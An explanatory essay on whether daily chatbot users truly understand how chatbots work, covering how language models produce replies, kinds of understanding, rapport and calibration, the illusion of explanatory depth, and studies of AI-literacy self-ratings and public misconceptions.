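# Rapport with chatbots and the illusion of understanding how they work

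## What would it mean to understand a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. Some people talk to one every day. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study what these users learn about the chatbot and what they only feel they know.

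Suppose a woman has talked to the same assistant every day for eight months. She drafts emails and plans meals with it, and on bad days she tells it what went wrong at work. When a friend asks whether she understands the assistant, she says, "I know how it thinks." *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) describes a very similar user, who skips the assistant's explanations as redundant and is then at a loss when it does something unexpected. The position paper offers this user as an illustration, without data. Whether the woman is right depends on what she means, and judging that requires a rough idea of what there is to know about a chatbot.

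### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that followed. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* is 50% and about 4.6 if *p* is 1%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average penalty. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is an approximation to how language continues in a given context, not a table of stock answers.

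When the woman sends a message, the network computes a probability for each possible first token of the reply. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next. The choice is usually partly random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Both answers are drawn from the same probability distribution, so neither is closer to what the assistant "really thinks".

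After pretraining, developers shape the assistant's manner by training the network on examples of instructions with good responses, and then with a reward signal derived from people's preferences between replies. Lin stresses that this further training changes the same weights that hold the network's knowledge, so the polite, helpful manner is part of the network itself rather than a filter over a neutral core. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the woman is talking to something like a character in a story that the network generates. Anthropic's summary of the theory, *The persona selection model*, expresses confidence that it captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confidence that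 it is complete or will stay true as the later training grows longer.

The network also reads instructions that the user normally never sees. The company that runs the assistant puts them in a text called the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. The software developer Simon Willison tracks these texts for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared two successive versions and found new lines that tell the model to keep its responses brief and to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". An automated summary he published with the comparison also lists the removal of rules against inviting the user to continue the conversation. Other blocks of instructions, including notes on memory, do not appear in the published text. A daily user who found Claude terser one morning, or more likely to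 prolong the conversation, might attribute the change to its mood or to their friendship, when Anthropic may have edited the instructions.

The word "memory" misleads people in a similar way because it covers three different things. Lin distinguishes what the weights encode from training, what is in the text of the current conversation, and what the product stores elsewhere, such as logs and user profiles. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so if the assistant mentions the name of the woman's sister in a new chat, software has most likely copied a stored note into the text the network processes.

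Many current assistants also write out some reasoning before they answer. The network generates this reasoning token by token, like any other text. The reasoning then becomes part of the input for the answer, which is why working through a problem in writing can improve the result. The app may display the reasoning, a summary of it, or nothing. The reasoning may not accurately describe how the network produced the answer.

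### Functional, predictive and mechanistic understanding

In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use an alarm clock's beep to distinguish two kinds of understanding. Mechanistic understanding concerns parts and causal processes, such as the circuit that connects a power source to the buzzer, while functional understanding concerns the beep's purpose, which is to wake the owner. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reduces the two to the questions "How does something work?" and "What is its purpose?" For a chatbot, it makes sense to count practical skill as functional too. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, call this "knowing how" and distinguish it from "knowing that". Anyone who has to catch a system's errors also needs to predict them, and knowing the system's purpose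 or mechanism doesn't guarantee that ability, so predictive understanding has its own row below.

| Kind | What the person knows | A test question |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the system is for and how to use it | How would you get it to shorten a letter without changing the tone? |
| Predictive | What it will do in a new case, including where it will fail | Here are ten questions you have never asked it. Which will it get wrong? |
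| Mechanistic | The causal steps that produce its output | What happened between your pressing "send" and the first word of the reply? |

After eight months, the woman would very likely pass the functional test, but her sentence sounds like a claim to one of the other two kinds of understanding.

People can predict what something will do without knowing how it works. In an example that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote, the philosopher Daniel Dennett can press a few buttons on an unfamiliar alarm clock and expect a noise some hours later, without thinking about the electronics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) retells his similar point that the practical way to predict a chess program's next move is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and it doesn't require any view about what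 goes on inside the program. So the woman could talk about her assistant as if it had a mind and still be right, provided her forecasts came true. Marks and colleagues even recommend that AI developers reason about the Assistant character in these human-like terms.

But such reasoning works only to the extent that the assistant fails where a person would. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw an answer to one question and predicted whether the same respondent would get another question right. When they predicted a correct answer, they were right more often about humans than about language models. Today's models make fewer mistakes than those of 2024, but that does not by itself make the remaining mistakes easier to predict.

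People can also use a system competently but be poor at saying where it fails. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 participants French speech with a machine translation into English. Another program had to answer a question from the English text. Participants could replace any sentence with a professional translation but lost points for doing so, so they scored best by replacing only the sentence whose error would spoil the answer. Participants with fluent or intermediate French got better at this with practice, but those with basic French did not and tended to replace more sentences, apparently to be safe. The groups were small, and a speech translator is not a chatbot, but the design is a good model for testing predictive understanding.

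Knowing how a chatbot works does not automatically make someone better at supervising it. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people watched one of two videos about a writing assistant before using it to write a cover letter. One video covered how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it works. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate language error. People who had seen the longer video did better on questions about the mechanism, such as whether the assistant filters the model's suggestions before displaying them. They also found the assistant easier to use, accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and handed in letters with more errors. These results call for caution because the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, the longer-video group had fewer native English speakers (42% against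 67%), and an eight-person pilot had pointed in the opposite direction. Still, the people who knew more about how the assistant works did not oversee it any better.

A wrong theory can support a useful habit. Some users in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that an assistant's memory lasts only within one chat. That belief leads people to open a new chat when the assistant gets stuck on a bad instruction, which may well work, even though the belief is false for any product that carries stored notes from one chat to the next.

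If "I know how it thinks" means full mechanistic understanding, nobody can truthfully say it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that designers specify how models learn but not what they learn. The general recipe described in the previous pages is public knowledge, but how billions of weights produced one particular reply is mostly unknown, even to the developers. It would be unfair to hold an ordinary user to a standard that specialists don't meet. A fair test is whether she has the recipe roughly right and, more importantly, whether she can predict what the assistant will do.

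### Trusting it, and learning from it

Understanding a chatbot differs from trusting it. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, and it can rise or fall without any change in what the user knows about it. A person who can predict an assistant's errors well may trust it completely with spelling but very little with medical questions. Someone else may trust it with everything because they find it friendly.

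It differs again from understanding a topic that the chatbot has explained. Buschmeier and colleagues use the example of a while-loop, a programming construct that repeats some instructions for as long as a condition holds. A student who learns about while-loops from a chatbot has learned about while-loops. They may know no more about the chatbot than before, although the pleasant experience of a clear explanation could easily spill over into a feeling that they do. (The explanation may also leave a false impression of understanding the loops, as Buschmeier and colleagues note of explanations in general.)

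In research, "mental model" can refer to a person's understanding of a chatbot or of a problem it helps them with. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) uses the term for people's beliefs about a programming problem that a chatbot helped them debug. Participants rated their confidence in true and false statements about the problem before and after using the chatbot. This is a sound way to measure what they learned about the problem, but it does not measure whether they understood the chatbot.

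### Rapport and calibration

Rapport means a user's sense of closeness, ease and mutual responsiveness in conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot need not feel anything for the user to have this experience. Researchers usually measure experiences like this with a questionnaire. Users rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel close to this assistant" or "our conversations flow easily" on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings. Another common method is to show users a series of circle pairs, each overlapping more than the last, and ask which pair looks most like the relationship.

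"It understands me" is a reasonable questionnaire item for measuring rapport, but "I understand it" is not, at least for the present question, because it measures the confidence that rapport might produce. A questionnaire that mixed the two would find a link between rapport and confidence even if none existed. Length of use is no substitute for measuring rapport either, since plenty of people use an assistant for years without feeling close to it.

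Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A person who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time is calibrated. Suppose the woman forecasts whether her assistant will answer each of 20 new questions correctly, and writes down how sure she is of each forecast. Her average confidence is 80%, but 11 of the 20 forecasts (55%) come true.

Overconfidence = average confidence − share correct = 80% − 55% = 25 percentage points.

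Her result is unlikely to be bad luck. If each forecast had an 80% chance of coming true, independently of the others, she would get 11 or fewer right only about once in a hundred such tests. But even perfect calibration wouldn't show that she understood the chatbot. If she had written 55% beside every forecast, she would have been perfectly calibrated while being hardly better than a coin at telling which answers would fail. A proper test therefore measures accuracy as well as the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also needs actual forecasts, because a self-rating of understanding, such as 6 on a 7-point scale, is not a probability and so can't be used to calculate that gap.

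### The hypothesis

The idea that rapport misleads people about chatbots is really several claims in a row:

rapport → the user sees the chatbot as a person → confidence in understanding it rises → accuracy does not keep pace → the user checks its work less

Any of these steps could fail. People may enjoy an assistant's company and still see it only as software. Seeing it as a person might lower their confidence instead of raising it, since most of us find a new colleague harder to predict than a calculator. And accuracy may well rise along with confidence, because months of daily conversation supply a lot of evidence. Most of the participants Han and colleagues tested learned from experience where the translator went wrong.

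Friendly users may not learn as well as those participants did. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) cites research in which users who treat a system as a social actor, capable of "missteps", forgive its errors and so keep their picture of it despite evidence that should have changed it. Users are not so forgiving of a translator when they lose six points for missing one of its errors.

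The last step is open to doubt. A confident user may keep checking because the stakes are high, and a user who feels no rapport may stop checking because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. The confidence gap could also exist without rapport, because people overestimate how well they understand even impersonal devices (psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth). If rapport causes the gap, the gap must be larger among people who feel rapport than among equally experienced people who don't.

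Even that comparison would not show the direction of causation, since feeling that they understand something can make people fond of it. To settle this, an experimenter would have to make the same assistant warmer for some users than for others, give everyone the same amount of practice, and then score their forecasts.

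## Why do people overestimate how well they understand how things work?

People overestimate how well they understand objects they feel no rapport with, such as zippers, toilets and sewing machines. Psychologists have measured this illusion of explanatory depth and proposed several causes for it, but not all of them apply to chatbots.

### Rozenblit and Keil's procedure

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, then at Yale University, named the illusion in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Their procedure is described below. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz later repeated it with changes in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (2011).

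1. Participants learn to use a 7-point scale. They read examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding and see which rating each deserves.
2. They rate how well they understand each item on a long list (48 items in one version), including a zipper and a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of a few of these items, then rate their understanding of those items again.
4. They answer a diagnostic question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, and rate themselves again. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, for example, asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump causes air to enter the chamber.
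5. They read a short expert account and, in the light of it, rate how well they had understood the item before reading.
6. They rate how well they understand it now.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how things work. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, cite an effect size of 0.49 standard deviations, which other researchers calculated from two of the 2002 studies. If the ratings were normally distributed, the average rating after explaining would be at about the 31st percentile of the ratings before. This drop is moderate and easy to reproduce. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

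Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge. Participants rated how well they knew facts such as national capitals, procedures such as baking a cake, and the plots of films, then produced what they knew and rated themselves again. Their ratings for procedures did not drop, and their ratings for facts and film plots dropped much less than ratings for devices had. A likely reason is that people can check this sort of knowledge quickly. Someone who thinks she knows the capital of Hungary can try to recall its name, but a vague picture of how a toilet flushes can feel complete until she has to write it down.

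Knowing how to get a good letter out of an assistant is knowing a procedure. On this evidence, the woman who talks to her assistant every day probably judges her skill at this fairly accurately, but her opinion of how the assistant produces the letter is more doubtful.

### What does a lower second rating show?

Critics have offered several explanations of the drop that do not involve people discovering their ignorance. One is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. If nothing changes between two noisy ratings, then

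expected second rating = average + reliability × (first rating − average).

If ratings average 4 and have a reliability of 0.7, a person who first rates her understanding at 6 will on average rate it at 5.4 the next time, even if she has learned nothing. But someone who starts at 2 will on average rise to 2.6, and across a whole group these changes cancel out. Regression to the mean can lower the group's average only if experimenters select people or items with high first ratings. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had everyone explain the same two objects, a zipper and an air pump, and still found a drop under the original instructions. Regression would be a problem in a study that recruited people who say they know ChatGPT very well and then measured a drop in their ratings.

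Participants may also lower their second rating because being asked the same question twice suggests that their first answer was wrong. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility and also the initial elevation bias, which is people's tendency to give higher ratings on a subjective questionnaire the first time, even if nothing happens before the second. The comparison with facts and procedures is good evidence against both explanations, since those participants also rated themselves twice. It isn't conclusive, because people who have just written a poor explanation can guess what the experimenter expects, and naming ten capitals correctly gives no such hint.

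In two of their three experiments, Meyers and colleagues therefore added a group that copied out a text instead of explaining. They also had people re-rate items they had not explained. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the five devices they had not explained as well as for the one they had. In later experiments, trying to explain one kind of thing also lowered ratings for another kind. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms.

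That result is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation. Someone who struggles to explain a zipper has found a gap in her knowledge of zippers, not of snow. Perhaps she generalises and thinks, "I probably know less than I thought about all of these." Or perhaps she now interprets the scale differently and expects a better understanding of herself before she gives a 5. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment that fits either interpretation. People lowered their ratings after only reflecting on whether they could explain something, and five seconds of reflection had as much effect as twenty. If they had been composing silent explanations and finding gaps in them, the extra time should have lowered their ratings further.

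So part of the drop probably comes from a stricter standard. But the experimenters had already asked for that standard by giving participants training examples of what counts as deep understanding, and participants still rated themselves too generously. When Rozenblit and Keil warned people that a test was coming, which gave them every reason to be strict from the start, the drop became smaller but did not disappear. A pair of self-ratings can't establish how much anyone knows, because that requires scoring their answers.

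### Drawing a bicycle

The psychologist Rebecca Lawson (2006) did so with bicycles. She gave people a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. In case they drew badly, she also had them pick the right arrangement of each part from four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would stop the bicycle from working properly. The table shows the share of people who made at least one such mistake, and how people rated their knowledge of how bicycles work on a 7-point scale before and after the test.

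| Group | People | Rating before | Error in drawing | Error in choosing a picture | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, no hint | 81 | 4.6 | 44% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 4.2 | 60% | 55% | 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 5.4 | 9% | 13% | 5.6 |

The most common mistake was to loop the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Some people connected the front and back wheels with a rigid piece of frame, so the bicycle couldn't steer at all. Nearly all the non-experts could ride a bicycle. The hint did not help, and the second group's error rate was higher mostly because of who was in the group.

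Non-experts lowered their ratings by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, which was not a statistically significant change, although about half of them had just drawn a machine that would not work. The experts raised theirs, which counts against the idea that people always give lower ratings the second time. In every group, people who first rated themselves higher made fewer errors. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.43 in size, so the ratings accounted for at most about 18% of the variation in errors. Lawson's results suggest that the size of a drop in ratings is not a reliable measure of overconfidence.

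The cycling findings also bear on whether long use of a chatbot teaches people how it works. Most of the experts cycled at least weekly, and they did well, so people can learn how a device works from experience. But the experts had been looking at chains and pedals for years, and some had repaired them. In eight months with the assistant, the woman has seen only text, not the process that produces it.

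### Mistaking what is in view for what is in the head

Lawson tested another 58 non-experts who could look at a real bicycle while they drew, and their error rate was only 16%. People can work out a lot about a bicycle by looking at it, and may then think they are remembering what they are actually seeing. Rozenblit and Keil thought this was one source of the illusion. In their data, people claimed to understand devices better when more of the parts were visible.

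Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so they may really be easier to understand. In their own first experiment, they asked 329 students, "How well do you understand how a ___ works?", for the same 41 devices, such as a car, a stapler and a desk fan. Half the students saw a photograph of each device whole, and the other half saw it opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. The exposed version got the lower rating for every device except a spray bottle, where there was almost no difference.

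Exposing the parts therefore made people less confident. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because people can watch a bicycle chain turn but can't see a dismantled stapler's parts move in a photograph. Some of the students may also have seen parts they hadn't known about and reasonably lowered their ratings.

A chatbot has no visible working parts. If seeing a mechanism were the only source of the illusion, people should be less overconfident about how chatbots work than about how bicycles work. But users can read a chatbot's replies, which appear a few words at a time, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. If a user asks how the chatbot arrived at its answer, it will give a clear explanation. She may think this explanation shows her how the chatbot works, whether or not it is accurate.

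There is indirect evidence that such a display could raise confidence. Zemla and Corral write that people judge their own understanding within seconds, using cues such as familiarity and ease of processing. They describe an experiment in which people became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a video of a pilot landing one, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another, people thought they understood findings about the brain better when the findings came with a brain image than when they came with a bar graph giving the same information. A chatbot's fluent talk about itself might well have the same effect, but these experiments did not involve chatbots.

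### No clear place to stop

An explanation of a mechanism can always go deeper. A zipper closes because the slider pushes the teeth together. The teeth hold because of their shape, the shape holds because the material is rigid, and so on down to chemistry. A person who can give the first step may feel that she has explained the zipper. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies this idea to physics lessons, where learners assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism. Keil has since extended the point to scientists in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026), which uses the example of why we can see through glass. People once accepted "because it is transparent" as an answer, but the best current explanation comes from quantum field theory.

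This cause easily applies to chatbots. Many people can say that a chatbot "predicts the next word", an explanation that is short, satisfying and roughly true. It leaves out how the network arrives at its probabilities and, at a lower level, which internal computations led to a particular reply. Someone who stops at this explanation has no obvious sign that there is more to know.

Shiffrin and colleagues list a related error, the belief that the best experts fully understand the things we don't. Zemla and Corral cite research in which people claimed to understand a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it. This does little harm with a zipper, because somebody does know how it works. But the knowledge needed to trace any given chatbot reply to its causes mostly doesn't exist yet, so users who assume that engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI have it are more confident than they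 should be.

### Rarely having to explain

Most people go for years without having to explain how a toilet works, so they never find out that they can't. This is why some researchers use explanation tasks to reduce overconfidence. Chatbot users are in much the same position. A user quickly finds out whether an email the assistant wrote is any good, but not whether her theory of how it wrote the email is right, so she can keep believing a wrong theory however many good emails she gets.

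If a friend does ask her how the assistant works, she can put the question to the assistant, which is always open on her phone, and read out the reply. She could not get an explanation of a zipper from the zipper itself. Zemla and Corral cite experiments in which people believed they understood things better when they had access to information on the internet. Reading a good explanation may teach her something, but it does not show her what she could have explained alone, which the third step of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is designed to find out.

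How much effort people put into judging themselves may also matter. Gaviria and Corredor asked college students to rate how well they understood events in their country's history, with some of them under time pressure and holding harder material in memory. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion. In exploratory analyses, however, students under high load did worse on the memory tasks, and students who did worse on these tasks showed a larger illusion. More analytical thinkers showed a smaller one. In Zemla and Corral's experiment with photographs, students with better working memory gave themselves lower ratings, but they did not find this in their other experiment. People who judge quickly and without full attention may plausibly rely on how familiar a thing feels, and a chatbot they use every day feels very familiar, but the evidence is too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion.

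Evidence that social pressure contributes to the illusion is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a larger illusion for topics that people think they ought to know about, which may now include AI, but the effect did not appear in the 2024 experiment. They also cite a finding that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field but not everyday matters such as Wi-Fi. If this also applies to informal expertise, the colleague everyone consults about chatbots may be more overconfident than the people who consult her.

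### "Can I use it?" and "How does it work?"

The remaining cause is that people confuse functional understanding with mechanistic understanding. In English, "How does this work?" can refer to either. Zemla and Corral observe that someone who asks this while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Likewise, a participant who reads "how well do you understand a zipper?" may think of the zippers she has closed, and realize only at the third step that the experimenter meant the mechanism.

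Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students. Some rated how well they felt they understood each object, as in the original instruction, while others rated how deeply they understood its physical and mechanical workings. The second wording shrank the later drop in ratings by 0.60 standard deviations, removing it for the air pump and reducing it for the zipper. The groups were small, the study used only two objects, and nobody independently scored the explanations.

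Zemla and Corral's second experiment used no pictures. Before rating each of the 41 devices, some of the 381 students judged whether a statement about an unrelated mechanism was true, for example that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged statements about purpose, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. A control group only rated the devices. The average ratings were 4.84 after mechanistic statements, 5.10 after functional ones and 5.11 with no statements. The last two averages are nearly identical, which suggests that people think about function by default. Zemla and Corral treat this result cautiously, since finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

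They also concede that the mechanistic statements were harder. A student who has just struggled with a statement about serotonin may feel less clever in general and so lower her rating for staplers. Against this, the devices whose ratings fell most in the photograph experiment also tended to fall most here, though the correlation was modest (0.32). The drop was only about a quarter of a point, compared with more than a full point for the photographs. Neither experiment tested whether the students could explain the devices, so the results show what changes people's ratings but not which ratings were more accurate.

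Confusing what a thing does with how it works cannot fully explain the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose and which nobody operates. The illusion seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that mixing up function and mechanism was a small factor. The later experiments suggest that they may have underrated it. McCarthy, Courtney and Keil describe people as acutely sensitive to the difference between function and mechanism, but people seem not to apply the distinction when they rate their own understanding.

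Of the proposed causes, this one fits chatbots best, because they are unusually easy to use and hard to explain. A beginner can get useful work from an assistant within minutes by typing as she would to a colleague, without learning anything about tokens or weights.

Chatbots, unlike zippers, also lead people to confuse predicting with explaining. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that when a model predicts well, people get the impression that they understand what it describes. They tell how Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable, but gave an explanation that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different problems. Similarly, a user who correctly predicts that her assistant will soften a harsh email has some predictive understanding, at least of how it handles emails, but she may be quite wrong about why it does so.

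Researchers have since applied Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to ChatGPT, where the wording of the first question matters a great deal. People asked "How well do you understand ChatGPT?" could give an honest rating of how well they can use it, a hopeful rating of how well they can predict it, or an overconfident rating of how well they know how it works, all on the same 7-point scale.

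## How well do chatbot users know how chatbots work?

In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 high-school and university students, none of them majoring in computer science, to rate their "understanding of how ChatGPT works". This was in the spring of 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The students first completed Rozenblit and Keil's training with the 7-point scale, in which a 4 stood for partial understanding. Their average rating was a modest 4.17, about the same as Lawson's non-experts gave themselves for bicycles.

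Eighty of the students then tried to explain, step by step and without gaps, how ChatGPT produces its responses. The other 90 read a warning adapted from one Erasmus University Rotterdam had sent its students. It mentioned fraud, and said that plagiarism software would probably detect AI-generated text and that such text may rely on unreliable or non-existent sources. It did not explain how ChatGPT works. Both groups then rated their understanding again.

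Ratings fell among the students who had tried to explain and rose among those who had read the warning. The published statistics imply a fall of roughly half a point and a rise of roughly a quarter of a point. Elsayed and Verheyen report an effect size of 0.013 for this difference between the two groups' changes (the interaction), or about 1.3% of the variation in ratings. They call the figure partial eta squared, which excludes stable differences between students, but their test statistic implies a partial eta squared of about 0.12. The smaller number probably includes those differences. If so, the effect was small relative to the differences between students, but larger relative to how much each student's rating varied between the two occasions.

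The rise is odd, because reading a text that doesn't explain how ChatGPT works shouldn't improve anyone's understanding of it. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that students may have felt they were supposed to understand ChatGPT better after reading about it. Or they may have interpreted "how it works" so loosely that any information about ChatGPT counted. Like the rise among Lawson's cycling experts, this one counts against the idea that people just give lower ratings the second time. But every group was given something to do between the two ratings, so part of the difference between the groups comes from the warning's effect.

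Some evidence supports the loose reading. About 36% of the explanations described how to use ChatGPT or what it can do, such as "I ask it questions and it answers me," although the instructions had asked for a mechanism. The share of students with no mechanism to offer was probably higher originally, because Elsayed and Verheyen excluded anyone who wrote nothing or gave an empty answer, such as "I know how it works." Those students may well have been the most overconfident.

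Nobody scored the explanations for accuracy, so the experiment can't show how overconfident the students were. The instructions may also have misled people. They told students to consider how ChatGPT's information is "selected, verified, and worded", although a language model has no built-in step at which it verifies what it writes. Some students may have lowered their ratings because they couldn't describe something that doesn't happen. Elsayed and Verheyen did not measure rapport either, and few students could have built up much of it with a five-month-old product. (The lower ratings also left students just as willing to hand in ChatGPT's text as their own.)

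### Do people who say they know more score higher?

A test with right and wrong answers is a better check on people's self-ratings than asking them to rate themselves again. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test of AI literacy, meaning knowledge and skill in using and judging AI systems. The correlation between self-rated and tested AI literacy was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156).

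A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's self-rating fixes her test score exactly, and 0 that it gives no indication of it (at least along a straight line). Squaring 0.055 gives 0.003, so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. Another way to understand the number is to pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher self-rating also has the higher score. If both measures follow a normal distribution,

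chance of winning the bet = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

If *r* = 0.055, then of two people picked at random, the one who rates their own AI literacy higher also knows more about 52% of the time. At the top of the interval, 0.156, the figure is 55%. With the correlations Lawson found for bicycles, 0.35 to 0.43, it would be 61% to 64%. Self-ratings were a rough guide to who knew more about bicycles, but they were close to useless for AI literacy.

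A correlation between self-ratings and scores can't show whether most people were overconfident, because it compares people's rankings and ignores their average level. If everybody rated themselves far too high by the same amount, self-ratings would still predict scores well. The correlation could also be zero in a group that was not overconfident overall, with half the people rating themselves too low and the other half too high.

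Noise in the questionnaires doesn't explain much either. In one of the three studies, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025), 514 German-speaking adults took a long multiple-choice test, later cut to 51 questions, and filled in a short self-rating questionnaire. Their test scores and self-ratings correlated at 0.04, or about 0.05 after correcting for the unreliability of both measures. The test does seem to measure something real, since scores on it correlated at 0.58 with questions from earlier tests and at 0.42 with a computing quiz, and people with a computer science background did better than the rest.

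A more likely reason is that people have no common standard for rating themselves. In all three studies, participants rated how well developed various abilities were, using a questionnaire that doesn't describe a good or poor level. A woman who chats with her assistant every day may compare herself with her parents and choose an 8 out of 10, while a programmer who compares himself with his colleagues may choose a 5. Both could be answering honestly, but someone who used their ratings to decide which of them needed training would wrongly pick the programmer.

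The pooled result rests on weak evidence, as Verí acknowledges. All three studies come from one research programme, used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire and tested German speakers. The largest accounts for 77% of the weight, and its published figures are inconsistent. It reports a correlation of 0.05 with a *p*-value of 0.11, but with 2,131 participants that correlation should give a *p*-value of about 0.02, and a *p*-value of 0.11 would fit about 1,000 people. Without this study, the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which excludes only very strong correlations. Verí had also found other studies but had not finished extracting their results. The tests cover AI in general, and only nine of the 51 questions that Markus and colleagues kept are about generative AI, which produces text or images.

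Results from outside that programme are similar, however. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan with questions set in realistic classroom situations. For one question, they had to identify which task suits a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's choice of words more random. The teachers also rated their own grasp of AI concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. The twelve correlations between these four self-ratings and three kinds of test score were all between 0.07 and 0.24. In a study of 83 people, also described by Verí, scores on a test of knowledge about generative AI predicted how well people did on tasks with an AI tool, but their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not.

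Zhang and colleagues then sorted the teachers into six groups with similar patterns of ratings and scores. In one group, 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored poorly, and in another, 59 rated themselves low but had near-average scores. Compared with their colleagues, then, more teachers underestimated than overestimated themselves. The analysis measures each rating and score by its distance from the average, so it would not show any overconfidence that all the teachers shared.

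Zhang and colleagues analysed teachers with and without earlier instruction in AI separately, and found overestimation only among those who had received it. Seventy-five of these 186 teachers rated themselves slightly above average but scored at or below it. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that earlier instruction goes with more accurate self-assessment, pointing out that the overestimation was mild. Their results fit at least as well with the idea that a short course can lead people to overestimate their expertise. Neither interpretation is secure, because the study did not follow anyone through a course.

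Self-report seems to work better for habits than for knowledge. Verí describes a questionnaire on how people verify and reflect on an AI system's output. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. Someone choosing a colleague to check a chatbot's work might learn more by asking what she does with a surprising answer than asking how well she understands AI.

### What do users get wrong?

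Most people know what a chatbot is for but not how it produces a reply. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. In the survey, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, and a third thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write. Asked what a chatbot is doing when it responds, 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Random guessing among the four options would have produced 25%. The most common answer, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each one.

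The database answer has some basis, because many assistants now search the web before they reply. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend visit to a city. Most of them thought Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results, which is close to the truth.

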